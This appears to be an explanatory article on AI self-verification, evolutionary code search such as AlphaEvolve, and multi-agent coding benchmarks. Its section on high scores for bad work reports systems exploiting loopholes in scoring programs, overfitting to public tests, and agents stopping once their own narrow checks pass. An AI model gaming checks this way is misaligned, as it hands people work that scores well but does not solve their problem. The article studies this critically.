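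The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. When the evaluation project MathArena instead had each model write 32 solutions to every problem and choose the best, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 per cent, Grok-4 21.4 per cent and GPT-5 38.1 per cent.

That comparison does not control for computation, which may account for some of the gain. Huang and Yang ran the whole procedure "some number of times" to get a correct solution and did not report how many. An independent test still supports the method. MathArena ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a 2025 contest for university students, where it scored 94.5 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the model alone.

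The verifier's judgement comes from the same model that writes the proof, so it is not a true external check. It may still work because checking each step of a finished proof can be easier than finding the proof. Its prompt also forbids corrections, so it concentrates on finding faults. Repeated checks help too, though less than five independent reviewers would, because a model that misses an error once is more likely to miss it again.

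Part of the benefit probably comes from additional thinking tokens rather than verification. Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its 32,768 thinking tokens on the first attempt, and Huang and Yang judged that too few for a typical IMO problem. The second stage gave it more tokens to continue, much like the chains of unfinished attempts that Sharma and Chopra tested.

### How often a model verifier is wrong

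Huang and Yang had the impression that the verifier seldom missed critical errors, but did not measure its error rate. Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, measured that rate for a similar system built from three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. The system writes 384 proofs of each problem, and two of the versions each judge every proof eight times. If no proof gets full marks in all 16 judgements, the system revises up to 16 of the best proofs using the verifiers' comments, for up to eight rounds. Earlier proofs stay in the pool, so a bad revision does not replace a good draft.

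To test the acceptance rule, the researchers used 300 proofs and a separate jury of models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic:

| Full-mark judgements needed | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The strictest rule rejects most correct proofs, but those proofs stay in the pool for later rounds. Accepting a wrong proof ends the search. If p is the share of proofs that are right, w the share of wrong proofs that the rule accepts and r the share of right proofs that it rejects, then the share of accepted proofs that are right is:

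p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)w]

If one proof in ten were right, this would be about 65 per cent when all 16 judgements must agree and 23 per cent when 12 are enough. The 300 proofs were unusually hard to judge, so both figures would probably be higher for ordinary candidates.

Revision seemed to help more than extra sampling in this system. With one of the three versions, 128 revisions raised the number of practice problems with an accepted proof from 7 to 12 out of 30. In a separate test with the same version, 128 more fresh attempts raised it only from 13 to 14. The two tests used different prompts and acceptance rules, so they aren't a controlled comparison.

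At the 2026 IMO, the system scored 30 points out of 42, one more than it needed for a gold medal. Its own verifiers and the outside jury both estimated about 32 because they gave too much credit to the proofs of Problems 3 and 6. On the practice problems, every judgement gave full marks to one accepted proof that a counterexample showed to be wrong. Asking the same models for more judgements would not have corrected these grading errors.

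### AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, avoids this difficulty by working only on problems where software can score the result. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes the system as an evolutionary search. A person supplies a starting program and a scoring program. At each step, AlphaEvolve picks an earlier program from its database, shows it to a Gemini model along with other programs and their scores, and asks for a change. It then runs and scores the new version, and adds promising versions to the database.

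The database keeps a variety of programs instead of only the best one, because a lower-scoring program may lead to a better design later. A loop that accepts only improvements can get stuck when every small change makes the score worse. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes a more selective version for speeding up encrypted computing, in which only top-ranked correct programs return to the database.

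The best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. A method based on work from 1969 needs 49. AlphaEvolve developed a search program through 15 successive changes, and that program found the new method. Exact arithmetic can confirm the result.

Novikov and colleagues also tested whether building on earlier programs mattered by giving the model the same starting program every time, so no attempt could use an earlier one. With the same computing budget, this setup did worse on both problems they tried. The test is small, with three runs per setting, but it directly compares a sequence with independent attempts.

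Google also used AlphaEvolve to write a rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centres. The researchers scored candidate rules in a simulator, then tested the best one on recent workloads not used in the search. After Google adopted it, the rule recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of the company's computing capacity.

### Evolution compared with fresh attempts

Outside tests of similar systems have found smaller advantages. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) compared methods on nine mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. Independent attempts matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system, on four of the problems. A simple sequential method, which conditions new attempts on earlier ones, matched or beat it on six.

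*LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) explains that counting attempts can mislead, because independent sampling could make five to seven times as many attempts as evolutionary search with the same number of tokens. With Claude Haiku 4.5, evolutionary search was still 1 to 7 per cent better on a circle-packing problem and 17 to 26 per cent better on the Heilbronn problem, which involves spreading points out so that no three form a very small triangle. Whether evolutionary search was worth the extra tokens per attempt depended mainly on the problem.

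In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) analysed 121 runs, each with 100 steps, of four evolutionary systems. The best program typically came from a chain of only six edits on mathematical problems and four on programming contests. About 30 per cent of the lines that models added were identical to lines already deleted from earlier versions of the same program. After a rollback, the next agent has the old code but doesn't know what has already failed, so Pelleriti and colleagues suggest showing the model a record of deletions.

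### Checking against a reference program

Most software projects don't have a single score to improve. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied agents that had to build whole programs without seeing the tests used to grade them. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent gets a working copy of the program it has to rebuild. It can't read the source code, but it can run both programs on any input and compare their outputs. The other benchmark, NL2Repo, provides only a written specification.

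The researchers compared a single agent with a main agent that could give parts of the job to subagents, which work in parallel. They used 30 random tasks from each benchmark. Scores show the share of hidden tests passed:

| Model and benchmark | Single agent | With subagents | Cost, single | Cost, subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, NL2Repo | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ProgramBench | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
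| GPT-6 Sol, ProgramBench | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, ProgramBench | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

The gains were small relative to what they cost. More than half of GPT-6.1 Sol's gain came from one task, and two runs of the same setup on the same task typically differed by about 7 points.

Subagents helped more on hard ProgramBench tasks, where single agents often stopped too early. In all 17 single-agent runs that the researchers read, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed. One agent that was rebuilding a database tool stopped without ever connecting it to a database.

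Lyu and colleagues therefore ran a single agent on 16 hard tasks with an extra sentence telling it to try out the reference program thoroughly before starting. The last column shows the typical number of commands that compared the two programs, for the single agent, the team with subagents, and the single agent with the extra sentence.

| Model | Single agent | Gain with subagents | Gain with extra sentence | Comparisons |
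|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | +8.8 | +6.7 | 15.3, 17, 23.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | +6.0 | +0.8 | 7, 26, 8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | +2.8 | −1.5 | 19, 56, 10 |

The sentence substantially raised the average score only for GPT-5.6 Sol, the only model it prompted to make many more comparisons. It added 50 per cent to the cost, while subagents added 275 per cent. Lyu and colleagues conclude that the score correlated more closely with the amount of checking than with the number of agents.

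The evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol's median gain from the sentence was 1.3 points, against 4.9 from subagents, so a few tasks account for much of the average gain. Its subagents also gained the most while doing barely more comparisons than the single agent. The number of comparisons doesn't show how much of the program they covered, and dividing the work may have helped in other ways.

### Starting again with the same code

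Lyu and colleagues also tested whether a long conversation limits an agent's progress. They took code that a single agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours. They gave one copy back to the same agent, which continued its conversation, and the other to a chain of three-hour sessions, each starting with an empty conversation.

The chain improved faster during the first hour in all six comparisons, which covered three programs and two models. It finished clearly ahead in only one, with GPT-6.1 Sol on a tool for displaying differences between files. In that comparison, the agent that continued its conversation spent its first hour on syntax highlighting, the one unfinished item in its notes. Fresh sessions tested a wider range of features and passed 10 to 20 more tests within half an hour.

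Starting new sessions seemed to be harmful in BOBA-Bench, where they could not see the specifications of earlier requests. Here, a new session could run the reference program to find out what any feature should do. This difference may explain why the results differed, although neither study tested it.

Starting again with subagents improved the code sooner than the chain did, but gave no greater improvement for the same cost.

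### High scores for bad work

A loop can pass every check and still damage the program if the checks leave something out. In one of the long runs, GPT-5.6 Sol was rebuilding a compiler for the programming language Solidity and added an error check that rejected any text string followed by a line break. This also rejected every ordinary import line. The agent then ran 27 tests but missed the mistake because they all used one-line programs. Across the runs with subagents, Lyu and colleagues found 15 cases where a change to shared code blocked valid input for other features. The agent ran its own tests after 14 of these changes, but none included the blocked input.

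Repeated selection makes gaps in a check more dangerous, because the search favours programs that benefit from them. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. It matched the best known result on most and improved on several, but sometimes found loopholes in the scoring. For example, a problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, while the scoring program tests it only at certain points. A function that dips below zero between those points scores well without solving the problem.

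A score can mislead even without deliberate cheating, because after hundreds of attempts the highest-scoring version may just suit the particular tests. Pelleriti and colleagues rescored programs from the contest tasks on private tests and found that two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score improved while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points. Another system's private result on the same problem rose by 1,606 points.

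Keeping some tests out of the search, as Google did with its data-centre workloads, can reveal this kind of overfitting. But using those tests repeatedly to choose between versions would make them part of the search.

Qualities that nobody measures can decline too. On the mathematical tasks, programs typically grew to 1.33 times their original length and contained 1.70 times as many fixed numbers. Some growth may have been necessary, but the score did not penalize any of it. Developers can add such qualities to the check. Chapados and colleagues added code complexity, and AlphaEvolve can use a model to score simplicity. Developers can also protect parts of the work that are hard to test by limiting what an agent may edit.

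Writing a good check can take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months finding the hidden constraints that would steer it towards valid solutions.

### The cost of each improvement

Each attempt costs money whether or not the system keeps the result. If an attempt costs c and has probability p of producing an accepted improvement, the average cost of an improvement is c/p. At 10 cents an attempt, an improvement costs 50 cents when one attempt in five succeeds and $10 when one in a hundred does. The chance of success usually falls as the work gets better, so later improvements cost more.

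The 2026 IMO system found a full-mark proof of Problem 1 after generating 5.6 million tokens. Its submitted proof of Problem 6 earned one point out of seven. The researchers continued the search after the contest, and another 610 million tokens produced a better proof, which a panel of mathematicians unofficially gave four points.

Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve beat a known result sooner with 20 parallel processes than with two, but needed more model calls in total, which raised the cost. On that fairly simple problem, the least expensive approach was many runs with a cheap model, which cost a few dollars in all. On a harder problem, the cheap model could not find the most elaborate solutions.

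Some later improvements don't need a language model. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary searches on mathematical problems and adjusted their numerical settings with a standard optimisation method, using 24 test runs per program. Of the 15 adjusted programs they compared with the best score from the full search, 13 matched or beat it.
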